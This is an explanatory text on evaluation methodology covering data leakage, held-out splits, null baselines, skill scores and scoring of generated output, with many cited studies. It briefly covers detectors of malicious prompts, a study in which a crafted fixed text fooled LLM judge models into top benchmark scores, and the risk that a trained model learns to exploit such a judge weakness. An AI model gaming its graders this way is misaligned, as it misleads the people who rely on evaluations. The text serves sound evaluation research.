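The most direct way to measure this dependence is to leave a source out of training. Fomin did this with the malicious-prompt detectors. The main detector was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. It was applied to the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the internal values the model computes as it reads a prompt.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation (each random fifth of the data serves as the test set in turn) | 0.996 |
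| Separate test sets supplied with six of the datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out (each dataset serves as the test set for a detector trained on the others) | 0.912 |

An AUC of 0.996 means the detector ranks a benign prompt above a malicious one in about 1 of every 250 pairs. At 0.912, it does so in about 1 of every 11. The drop from cross-validation was 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models.

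Eleven of the 17 datasets left after the merger are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a detector can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A second classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. The problem also affects datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. On five of them, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the detector had not trained on the dataset being tested.

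These results show that a shortcut was available, but they don't prove that the detector relied on it. Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets from a related detector, and AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them. The scoring method may also explain part of the drop, since the leave-one-out AUC combines scores from 17 separately trained detectors that may not use the same scale. Accuracy on single datasets doesn't combine scores this way, and it was still 1 to 25 points lower than on the datasets' own test sets.

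Leaving out one dataset is too lenient a test if a very similar one stays in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful content. The detector's accuracy on the two was 71% when Fomin left out one at a time and 45% when both were left out. Leaving out both also changes what is tested, because the detector no longer trains on any dataset devoted to such requests. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, were exact copies across datasets, so leaving out one dataset still left copies of some of its prompts in training.

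Fomin's detectors are classifiers, and generators may lose more or less performance than they did. The problem still applies to generators because the leak is in the data. A generator trained on several sources also learns the quirks of each one, which improves its score on a test set from the same sources. Learning them directly lowers its perplexity, since text in a familiar style is easier to predict. Similarly, if a language model is trained to refuse harmful requests and most of those in its training collection begin "Write a tutorial on", it may learn to refuse that opening. Held-out requests from the same collection would not reveal the mistake.

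### Related entities

Test items can also be related to training items. Proteins descend from common ancestors, and chemists make many variants of a promising molecule. Related items tend to have similar properties, so a model can do well by recognising an item's family and predicting the family's typical value.

Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, measured this effect with 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or stop them from growing. The task was to predict how much of each peptide it takes to stop the bacterium *E. coli*. A linear model and a larger one, a small neural network, received the same numerical descriptions of the peptides, and the researchers compared three splits:

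- The random split ignores relationships.
- The MMseqs2 split uses a standard tool to group similar sequences and keeps each group on one side. The tool takes shortcuts to save time, so many test peptides still have a training relative above the intended limit of 50% identity.
- The Refnd split links peptides that are more than 50% identical, divides the resulting network into closely connected groups, and keeps each group on one side. It then deletes any training peptide that still has a link to a test peptide.

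The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured values. The figures for whole splits are averages over ten repeats, and the two similarity rows come from a single random split.

| Test peptides | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, all | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Random split, at least 80% identical to a training peptide (1,494) | 0.631 | 0.729 |
| Random split, at most 50% identical to any training peptide (231) | 0.448 | 0.498 |
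| MMseqs2 split | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd split | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network's lead shrinks from 0.065 on the random split to 0.022 on the MMseqs2 split, and disappears on the Refnd split. Someone who chose between the models using a random split would accept extra complexity that may not help with new families. The network still led by 0.05 on the random-split peptides least similar to the training set, so memorising related peptides may not explain its whole advantage, though this sample was small, at 231 peptides.

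Lavertu and colleagues matched the amount of training data across the splits, so differences in that amount can't explain the falling scores. They attribute the fall to reduced leakage, but they had no in-distribution control, so part of the fall may come from harder test peptides.

### Sets that differ by accident

The opposite fault occurs when two sets should come from the same distribution but do not. It has undermined much of the research on membership inference, the task of guessing whether a text or image was in a model's training data. Testing a membership inference method, called an "attack", requires examples from the training data, called members, and similar examples that were not in it. If the two groups differ in date or style, an attack can tell them apart without learning anything from the model.

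*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested eight published datasets with blind baselines, which never query the model. The baselines beat the best published attack on all eight, though by less than one point on three of them. The table shows the percentage of members that each method found while wrongly flagging a fixed share of non-members.

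| Dataset | How members and non-members differ | Non-members wrongly flagged | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, non-members from 2023 onwards | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | The site changed the format of its prefaces, including links that ended in ".htm" and later in ".html" | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
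| LAION-MI image captions | A translation program wrote the non-member captions and never produces certain characters | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers from February and March 2023 | Some research topics became more or less common within a month | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The creators of some of these datasets tried to prevent the problem. The Gutenberg dataset contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the member books were added to the website earlier than the non-members. Even without the prefaces, a blind baseline identified 16.6% of members from the books' text.

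Most of the blind baselines learned from labelled members and non-members, which gives them an advantage over attacks that use no such labels. An attack that loses to one of these baselines may therefore still get some information from the model. But on WikiMIA, just checking whether all the dates in a text fell before 2023 found 52.3% of members, which also beats the published attack, so a score on that dataset is no evidence that an attack works. Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers set aside a random test set before training.

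A result can still be informative when the blind baseline scores above chance. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tried to detect which whole datasets a model had trained on, using models that make predictions from tables of data. As a blind baseline, they ran the same procedure on a different model that had trained on none of the datasets. For one target, SAP-RPT-1-OSS, the AUC was 0.99 against 0.69 for the baseline, a large gap that differences between the datasets cannot explain. For another, TabDPT, a logistic regression got 0.675 against 0.686 for the baseline, so its above-chance score is not evidence of a leak.

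#### A test set that is too easy

Researchers use the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) to test both classifiers and image generators, usually with its official split into 73,257 training and 26,032 test images. In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) checked this split with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features from an image classifier and is lower when the sets are more similar. Two random parts of the training set had an FID of 3.3, but a part of the training set and a part of the test set had an FID of 16.7. When they mixed all the images and split them again at random, the FID between training and test images also fell to 3.3.

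The official test set seems to contain a larger share of easy images. As a result, a diffusion model and another image generator gave higher probabilities to the test images than to the images they had trained on. A tester might mistake this for unusually good generalisation. With the new split, both models gave slightly higher probabilities to their training images, as one would expect.

Classifiers did about equally well with either split, which may be why the mismatch went unnoticed. A split that works for classification can therefore be unsuitable for a generator. The same mismatch could distort the results of a test for data copying, which also relies on held-out images.

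### High scores from assumptions built into the model

A sound split can still mislead if the model's design supplies part of the answer. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, built two sets of picture puzzles to show this. Each picture contains one coloured shape, and the model has to draw the result of an action. In one set the action moves the shape left or up, and in the other it rotates the shape by 90 or 180 degrees. Two shapes, two colours and two actions give eight combinations, four of which are in the training data. An answer counts only if the whole image is right.

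Four existing types of network, including a Transformer and one designed to represent objects separately, failed on the unseen combinations. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis then designed two networks that were identical except for one built-in assumption, which suited only one set of puzzles. This assumption allowed near-perfect accuracy on unseen combinations in that set, but made performance worse where it did not fit. The networks' last hidden layer, which they designed for people to inspect, showed that the successful network had not learned reusable building blocks.

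The high score is still good evidence that the network can handle those unseen combinations, but it does not support the broader claim that the network learned to break pictures into parts and recombine them. Inspecting the internal features can reveal that the network has not learned this, even before anyone has built a second task on which it fails.

But most networks have no layer designed for people to read, and researchers need to agree on what compositional features would look like. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis expect a fairly small number of symbol-like features, a theoretical position others may reject. Finding a feature also doesn't prove that the model depends on it, as the 14 removed features in the malicious-prompt study showed. Testing on a second task that needs different assumptions is often easier than inspecting features, and the two researchers recommend doing both.

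### Checking a split

The following checks look for all of these faults in the data. Most are cheap, but leaving out whole sources requires retraining the model.

1. Search for neighbours. For each test item, find the most similar training item, first by exact match and then with a similarity measure that suits the data. Read some of the closest pairs. Remove exact copies, and remove near-copies if they are closer than the claim allows. Finding no matches is only weak reassurance, because a word-based search can miss a paraphrase. Large datasets need an approximate search, since even the 11,059 peptides form 61 million pairs, and such a search will miss a few neighbours.

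2. Score by distance to the training data. Group the test items by their similarity to the nearest training item and score each group separately. If the score falls steeply as similarity falls, the overall figure depends heavily on familiar items, and the score for unfamiliar items is the one to report for a claim about new cases. An in-distribution control can show whether those items are also harder. If hardly any test items are unfamiliar, the test cannot support the claim.

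3. Train a classifier to tell the sets apart. Label every item as "training" or "test", train a simple classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. For a random split, the AUC should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher value means that the sets differ by accident. For a deliberate OOD split, a high AUC is expected. Anyone can separate two-digit from three-digit sums by counting characters, and this only confirms that the intended difference exists.

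In a deliberate split, it matters which features the classifier uses. This can be tested by hiding the intended difference, for instance by replacing every number with the same symbol, and retraining the classifier. If it still succeeds, the sets also differ in a way that the claim doesn't mention, and this could explain a low score. A result near 0.5 may mean that the shift is too small or that the classifier is too simple. For example, a classifier that only counts words could not separate "walk left" and "jump right" from "walk right" and "jump left".

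Training and test sets can be separable and still share structure, as they did in the topic split of the fake-news collection. A second classifier that predicts the source of each item helps to find such structure. If the source is easy to recognise and predicts the right answer, a model can use it as a shortcut.

4. Run a blind baseline. Remove whatever the task is supposed to require, such as the article or access to the model, and score what remains. If the baseline does as well as the model, the model's score is no evidence of the ability. If the baseline is above chance but well below the model, interpret only the margin between them. A baseline at chance rules out only the shortcuts that it was able to use. Shuffling the labels is a different check, which catches errors in the code. Verma's classifier scored an AUC of 0.497 with shuffled labels, so the code was sound, but the subject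 labels still gave away every answer.

5. Leave out whole sources. Retrain the model without each source in turn and test it on the missing one. A large drop means that the model depends on the habits of its sources or that the missing source is harder, and an in-distribution control can separate the two. After a small drop, check whether a closely related source remained in training. Report each source separately, because an average can hide complete failures. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's method caught 98.9% of the attacks in one dataset that it had not trained on. With those from a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, it caught none.

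6. Re-split the data. If the two sets should match, mix them, split them again at random and see whether the difference disappears, as it did for SVHN. If the data contain duplicates or relatives, keep each group on one side. For a deliberate OOD split, keep the rule but change which groups it holds out. If the score then changes a lot, the original result depended on which groups happened to be in the test set.

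## Choosing and computing null baselines

Removing hidden overlap between the training and test data makes a test fairer, but testers still need null baselines to measure how much of the score a program without the ability being tested could get. The choice of baselines matters because a model can beat random guessing by a wide margin and still do no better than a program that copies the most similar training example.

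### What each null may know

Nulls differ in how much information they can use. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from least to most.

| The null uses | What it does | Explanation that a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Answers at random, or always gives the same answer | The answer format alone makes this score easy |
| The average training answer | Always gives the mean or most common answer | The right answers hardly vary |
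| The unchanged input | Returns the input as its output | The right output is almost the same as the input |
| The nearest training example | Copies that example's answer | The test items resemble the training items |
| Surface statistics | Counts words or short runs of words (n-grams) | Vocabulary or style gives the answer away |
| Part of the input | Answers without the image, for instance | The rest of the input is enough |
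| An additive rule | Adds up the separate effect of each element | The elements barely interact |

Even trivial null baselines can score well. If 2% of the characters in a text are typing errors, a program that returns the text unchanged gets 98% of characters right. An agent that does nothing can pass some tasks, and a constant answer can get a high score from a language model that grades open-ended text.

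In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied the task of reading the log of an AI agent's failed run and naming the step where it went wrong. A rule that always names the last step was right 67–96% of the time, depending on the data. In most of the failures in their own collection, the agent gave up. Such failures have no single wrong step, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on failures with a decisive step the rule did little better than chance.

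Surface statistics can be just as effective. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a word-count classifier for a similar task, using runs of a text-game agent. The benchmark's creators had inserted one error into each run. Spotting such an error should require comparing steps. For example, the agent says a book is ready to be put down, although an earlier step noted that the book wasn't there. The classifier read each step separately, so it couldn't compare them, but it picked the faulty step in all 311 runs. It relied most on common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

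The additive rule matters for claims about combined effects. Suppose a model predicts what happens when a biologist switches off two genes in a cell at once. If adding the effects of switching off each gene alone predicts the result equally well, the model's score is no evidence that it has learned how the genes interact.

Whether a program counts as a null depends on the claim being tested. A language model that answers medical questions without seeing the accompanying X-rays is a null for claims about reading X-rays, but not for claims about medical knowledge.

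### Why the strongest null sets the bar

A high score is weak evidence that a model has the tested ability if even one program without that ability also scores well, however many weaker programs the model beats. If a model scores 62%, random guessing scores 25% and a program that sees only the question scores 55%, the relevant margin is the model's 7-point lead over the question-only program, not its 37-point lead over random guessing.

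The strongest null is hard to predict, so *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried several on each of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using up to 300 questions per benchmark. It gave the nulls more information in five stages. Each stage kept the nulls from earlier stages, so the best null score could not fall. A benchmark "broke" at the first stage where the best null came within 5 points of a reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, that saw frames from the whole video.

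| What the nulls could use | Benchmarks that broke at this stage |
|---|---|
| The answer options | 17 |
| The question as well | 13 |
| Answers to other questions in the test | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Did not break | 38 |

Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 failed against nulls that were given no video frames. Benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge tended to fail against nulls that used text or captions, while those of spatial and physical understanding tended to fail against nulls that used the answer options or disrupted video. A tester who ran only one kind of null would have missed many of these failures.

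The count may include benchmarks that leak nothing, because a null can also come close to the reference model when the reference model is bad at the task. Song and colleagues note that this was common among benchmarks that broke on the options alone, so some of those may just be too hard for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The captions are also a debatable null, since 32 descriptions in order contain much of what happens in a video. A program that reads them can't see the video but may still be able to follow events.

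### Removing part of the input

The best-known nulls of this kind come from natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone. On six of ten datasets, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common label, even though the task makes no sense without the premise. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports 69.17% accuracy for a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, a widely used dataset with three labels. Such models could predict many of the labels from word choice and grammar in the hypotheses.

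A null baseline given only one sentence of a pair can miss a shortcut that depends on both. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed this by planting one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The code words revealed the label only in combination. Nulls given one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model given both could get a perfect score without understanding either.

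#### Questions without the image

For multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text, the equivalent test is to ask the question without the image or video. The results vary widely between benchmarks. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 522 questions about things people infer at a glance from a picture or clip, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 53.6% right with the picture or clip and 6.6% without it. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark, four leading models got 82–85% right from the text alone, and adding frames changed their scores by −1.8 to +0.3 points. One of them answered every clinical safety question correctly without any frames, because those questions ask what a caregiver should do in principle.

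The answer format explains part of the difference. Guo and colleagues required free-form answers, whereas multiple-choice questions let a blind model eliminate options. *Moment-Video* (2026) used both formats and found that text-only accuracy was higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, where it was 1–11%.

A blind model can succeed through general knowledge or through patterns in the test itself. To separate the two, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divided each test into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until they had scored every part. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in videos, training raised the blind score from 24.7 to 42.7. One pattern in that test is that over half of the answers to its counting questions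 are "2". On MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without seeing an image, probably through general knowledge.

Testing only an untrained blind model would not have revealed how much of VSI-Bench can be answered without video. Such a model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice questions, close to its 24.2 on MMStar, a test designed to require vision. Training it on test answers then added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar. A null trained this way has information that the evaluated model lacks, but a model can legitimately learn the same patterns from similar training data. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without, so nearly all of the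 apparent progress in spatial reasoning was possible without the video.

#### Getting the best out of a blind null

A model run without images can do badly for reasons unrelated to the test, which makes the baseline too low. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks, using two prompts. It scored lower on all three when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when given the usual prompt. With the usual prompt, it often described an image that didn't exist and based its answer on that description.

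A blind run can also set the baseline too low. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the accuracy of LLaVA, an image-and-text model, fell from 94% to 50% on a balanced yes/no test when the images were removed. The model had answered "no" to every question, so it would have scored 50% however many clues the questions contained, and the drop doesn't prove that the test requires vision. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) also found that LLaVA without an image did worse than Vicuna, the language model inside it. A tester should therefore try the model with its usual prompt, the model with an instruction to guess, and a separate text-only model, trained on similar questions if possible, and use the highest score as the baseline.

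Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, across six benchmarks when the images were missing. That ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks has only yes/no questions, so random guessing would score 50% on average, which is 62.5% of the accuracy of a model that scores 80%. Their other main result is harder to dismiss. A small text-only model, trained on a chest X-ray benchmark's public questions, beat every leading multimodal model on the benchmark's held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

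#### Filtering out the easy questions

Some designers remove questions that blind models can answer. For *Kairos* (2026), a video benchmark, five language models tried 25,707 draft questions without the videos, and the designers removed the 19,430 that at least three models answered correctly. If the models had guessed independently among the four options, only about 10% of questions would have been removed, so luck explains few of the removals.

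Filtering changes the null, though. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On one five-option benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The 20% expected from random guessing is no longer the right comparison, because a model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would now score 0%. The filter removed all the questions it had answered correctly that way.

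### The skill score

The skill score expresses a model's margin over the null as a share of the largest margin possible:

skill = (model − null) / (ceiling − null)

The ceiling is the best attainable score, which may be below 100% if some answers are ambiguous or the measurements are noisy. If a model scores 62%, the null scores 55% and the ceiling is 90%, the skill score is 7/35 = 0.20, meaning the model has covered a fifth of the distance from the null to the ceiling. With random guessing at 25% as the null, the skill score would be 37/65 = 0.57, which makes the same model look almost three times as good. A skill score of 0 means the model matches the null, and a negative one means it does worse.

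For GPT-6 Astra on the questions of Guo and colleagues, the blind score of 6.6% can serve as the null and human accuracy of 93.1% as the ceiling. The skill score is then 47.0/86.5 = 0.54. Naagarajan and Streif instead use "skill score" for the plain difference between a method's score and the null's, so published figures aren't always comparable.

The formula can mislead in several ways.

An error in the ceiling changes the skill score more when the ceiling is close to the null. If the model scores 62 and the null scores 55, the skill score is 0.18 with a ceiling of 95, 0.35 with a ceiling of 75 and 0.70 with a ceiling of 65. Human accuracy is only a stand-in for the ceiling, since a model may do better than people. The choice of ceiling hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra, whose skill score falls only from 0.54 to 0.50 when the ceiling is raised from 93.1% to 100%.

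Choosing a null after seeing the test results can bias the comparison. A tester who tries many nulls on the test set and keeps the best one sets the bar slightly too high, because its score is probably partly luck. Reporting only the nulls that the model beats is a more serious mistake, and it sets the bar too low. Naagarajan and Streif avoid both problems by choosing the best of three fixed rules on a random half of the runs, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over many such divisions. Song and colleagues choose and score the best null on the same questions, so their nulls look a little stronger than they are.

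A model and a null can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. On another benchmark of agent failures, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a word-count null each identified the right step in 82 of 163 cases. The skill score is therefore 0, but both were right on only 36 cases, and each was right on 46 that the other missed.

The subtraction hides this because

model − null = gains − losses,

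where gains are the items that only the model gets right and losses are those that only the null gets right. In this case both are 28% of the test. If the two programs' successes were unrelated, they would share about 41 cases, so an overlap of 36 suggests that GPT-4.1 wasn't using the null's cues. The tie also depended on the mix of items. The null led by 17.6 points on errors that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4.1 led by 34.5 points on errors that agents had made themselves. Reporting gains and losses beside the skill score would reveal such cases.

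### Giving the null as many attempts as the model

Researchers often try a model with many prompts or settings and report the best result. This inflates the score even if the model has no ability. On 100 four-option questions, a random guesser scores 25% on average, but the best of 20 independent guessers averages about 33%. The fair baseline for the best of 20 attempts is therefore about 33%.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give a formula for this maximum random baseline. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, which comes from the binomial distribution. All t guessers get at most k right with probability F(k)^t. The best of them therefore gets exactly k right with probability F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t, and its expected accuracy is

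(1/n) Σ k · [F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t],

with the sum running over k from 0 to n. For 100 two-option questions and 10 attempts, this gives 57.5% instead of 50%. The effect shrinks as tests grow. On 1,000 four-option questions, the best of 20 guessers expects only about 28%.

Yauney and Mimno applied the baseline to six small language models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers. They deliberately chose a hard setting, with heavily compressed models and at most 200 questions per task. When they rechecked other researchers' published results, the corresponding share was between 3% and 10%.

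The correction for picking the best of several prompts applies only to scores on the data used to pick it. A tester who then scores that prompt once on fresh questions can compare the result with ordinary chance. Few papers give enough information for readers to tell whether a score needs the correction. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 on prompting with examples, three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of tries.

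The maximum random baseline assumes that the guessers are independent, but a model tends to give similar answers to similar prompts. A model has fewer chances to score well by luck in 20 related attempts than in 20 unrelated ones, so the baseline may be too strict.

The same principle applies to stronger nulls. Suppose the model's 62% in the earlier example was the best of 20 prompts on 100 questions, while the null's 55% came from a single run. If the null's true accuracy is 55% and its runs are independent, the best of 20 should reach about 64% on average, above the model's 62%. The simplest remedy is to run the null with the same 20 prompts and take its best result too.

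A different correction is needed when the model gets several tries at each question and one success is enough. With five independent tries at a four-option question, a guesser succeeds at least once 76% of the time. Requiring success on every try lowers the baseline instead. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% blind on single attempts, but it answered only 4 of the 522 questions correctly on all three of its blind attempts.

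### What a null says about how the model works

Comparing a model with a null baseline does not show how the model reaches its answers. A model that beats the null may be using the same shortcut slightly better, and one that ties with the null may still have the ability being tested. Finding out whether a model takes a shortcut requires a different experiment.

The same question can be answerable both from real evidence and by a shortcut. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The image shows the answer, but "gray" is a good guess without it. A correct answer from a blind null therefore doesn't show that a model with the image was guessing.

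One way to test whether a model relies on a cue is to change the cue without changing the right answer. Xu and Gao did this with the text-game agent. In 310 of its 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, an accident of how the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore scores 99.7%. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%, while two smaller models trained on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7–100%.

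Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the faulty step. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points. Across training runs, one of the trained models lost 98–99 points and the other lost 31–36. The extra text made the task slightly harder, but that explains at most 9 points. Comparing scores with the null would have ranked these models in the wrong order, because the models that matched the null depended on the shortcut, while GPT-4.1 scored 41 points below the null without depending on the shortcut.

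A model can also tie with a null baseline because of the metric. In another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, the task is to name all the faulty agents in a group conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on micro-F1, which gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only exactly correct lists counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%, a difference that micro-F1 had hidden. Testers can catch this early by scoring the nulls before they run any model and switching to a stricter metric if a trivial answer does well. Switching after seeing the model's results is riskier, because testers who try enough metrics will usually find one on which the model wins.

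## Scoring generated output without rewarding constant answers or copies

There are several ways to score open-ended output, such as an essay, a picture or a new molecule, and each can reward a program that has learned nothing general. Two null baselines expose most of these problems. A constant generator gives the same output to every request, and a memoriser returns randomly chosen training examples.

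| Scoring method | What a constant generator earns | What a memoriser earns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | The share of items its one answer happens to fit | The share of items that a randomly chosen training answer happens to fit |
| Likelihood of held-out data | The worst possible score | The worst possible score, unless every held-out item is also in the training data |
| Distance between distributions | A poor score | Often a better score than real models |
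| Judge model | Usually almost nothing, but sometimes a top score | Full credit whenever the copied text suits the request |

### Exact checks and likelihood

Exact checks are safest where they exist. A tester can run generated code, or compare a proposed molecule with the true one. The null baseline should still use all the information the task provides. *MassSpecGym* (2024), a benchmark for identifying molecules from mass spectrometry data, includes a null that builds random valid molecules with the right mass or formula, so a model gets no credit for matching the mass or formula alone.

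The goal in some tasks is to produce the best output rather than the correct one. *GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018) tests models on designing molecules that score highly on a given formula. One of its null baselines picks the highest-scoring molecules in the training data. A model that can't beat this baseline is no more useful than a search through known molecules.

Likelihood measures how much probability a model gives to real data, and perplexity is one way of expressing it. Copying training data doesn't raise the likelihood of held-out data. Meehan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that places a bell curve on every training point. As the curves narrow, the likelihood of the training data rises without limit, while the likelihood of held-out data eventually falls towards zero. A large gap between the two is therefore a sign of memorisation.

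Many image generators provide no exact likelihood, however, and a good likelihood doesn't guarantee good output. Suppose a program uses an excellent language model for 1% of its outputs and produces random noise for the other 99%. The program is useless, but its perplexity is almost the same as the excellent model's, because it gives every real document at least a hundredth of the probability that model does. This lowers the log-likelihood of each document by at most 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), which raises perplexity by less than 0.5% on a document of 1,000 tokens.

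### Constant answers and judge models

A judge model is a language model that grades other models' answers, often by choosing the better of two. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether constant answers could win on three benchmarks, using GPT-4-1106-Preview, an OpenAI model from 2023, as the judge.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 requests, ordinary constant answers that praised their own quality won less than 1% of comparisons. But Zheng and colleagues wrote a fixed text whose layout led the judge to misidentify the answers it was comparing, then improved the text with an automated search.

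| Benchmark | Fixed text as first written | After the search | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The search used a public set of requests and none from the benchmarks, so keeping test questions secret would not have prevented the cheating. AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for length because judges tend to favour long answers, but the fixed text was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

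The ordinary constant answers scored almost nothing. They are a better guide than the crafted text to what a model could score without answering the request if it wasn't designed to fool the judge, because such a model is unlikely to produce the crafted text by accident. The crafted text shows what a dishonest developer could gain. A model trained to score highly with the same judge might also learn to exploit a similar weakness without anyone intending it.

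The exact figures apply only to that judge and those instructions, so testers need to run nulls with their own judge and instructions. Another useful null gives each request a good answer to a different request. If it wins often, the judge is rewarding style over relevance. People should also read some of the winning answers, since a person would immediately reject the fixed text.

### Why copies score well on distribution distances

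A distribution distance compares a whole set of outputs with a set of real examples. The best known is FID, the image measure that revealed the mismatch in SVHN. A pretrained classifier turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The tester then calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

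Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If both sets have a mean of 5 but their standard deviations are 2 and 1, the distance is 1. The formula doesn't measure whether the generated images are new. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that testers normally calculate the real images' statistics from the training set, which a model can match perfectly by memorising it.

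Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, compared a memorised training set with a GAN, a type of image generator.

| Measure | GAN | Memorised training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against held-out images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |
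| Neural network divergence against held-out images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The memoriser wins easily on FID even when the reference images are held out, because the training set is itself a sample from the true distribution, so its means and covariances are close to those of any other large sample. Gulrajani and colleagues show more generally that if a measure needs only m outputs for an accurate estimate, a generator that has memorised m² real examples scores almost as well as the true distribution. For example, 200 random draws from 40,000 stored images contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and without repeats there is no way to tell from the sample that the store is finite.

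One proposal is to count a model as useful only if it is closer to the true distribution than its training set is. The last row of the table uses a measure on which the GAN can beat the memoriser. A new neural network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator scores badly if the network succeeds. Because the network can train on millions of outputs, it can learn to recognise images that keep recurring. But *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a measure of this kind was not robust to memorisation either, so a tester should run the memoriser on whichever measure they choose.

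Copying also distorts comparisons between real models. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) reports that memorisation was highly correlated with FID and Inception Score results in a large public competition. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on 10 to 100,000 images. At training set sizes where the models copied, FID improved with more data because the copies covered more of the variety in real images. Just past the size where copying stopped, FID got worse because the new images were blurred, then improved again with more data. Around that size, choosing a model by FID would favour the one that copies.

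Generated images can have a very good FID and still not look real. Yang and colleagues report that real validation images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, score 1.68 against the training images. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or less, and one that they trained directly on FID scored 0.72, yet people can easily tell generated images from real ones. Their alternative measure divides a generator's distance by that of the validation images and averages the result over six sets of features. Real images score 1 on this measure, and their best generator scored 1.89. The measure detects poor image quality, but a program that returned the entire training set would score 0, better than real images. *AdvFD* (2026) also reports that generators trained on particular features improve much more slowly on others, so generators should be tested on features that weren't used to train them.

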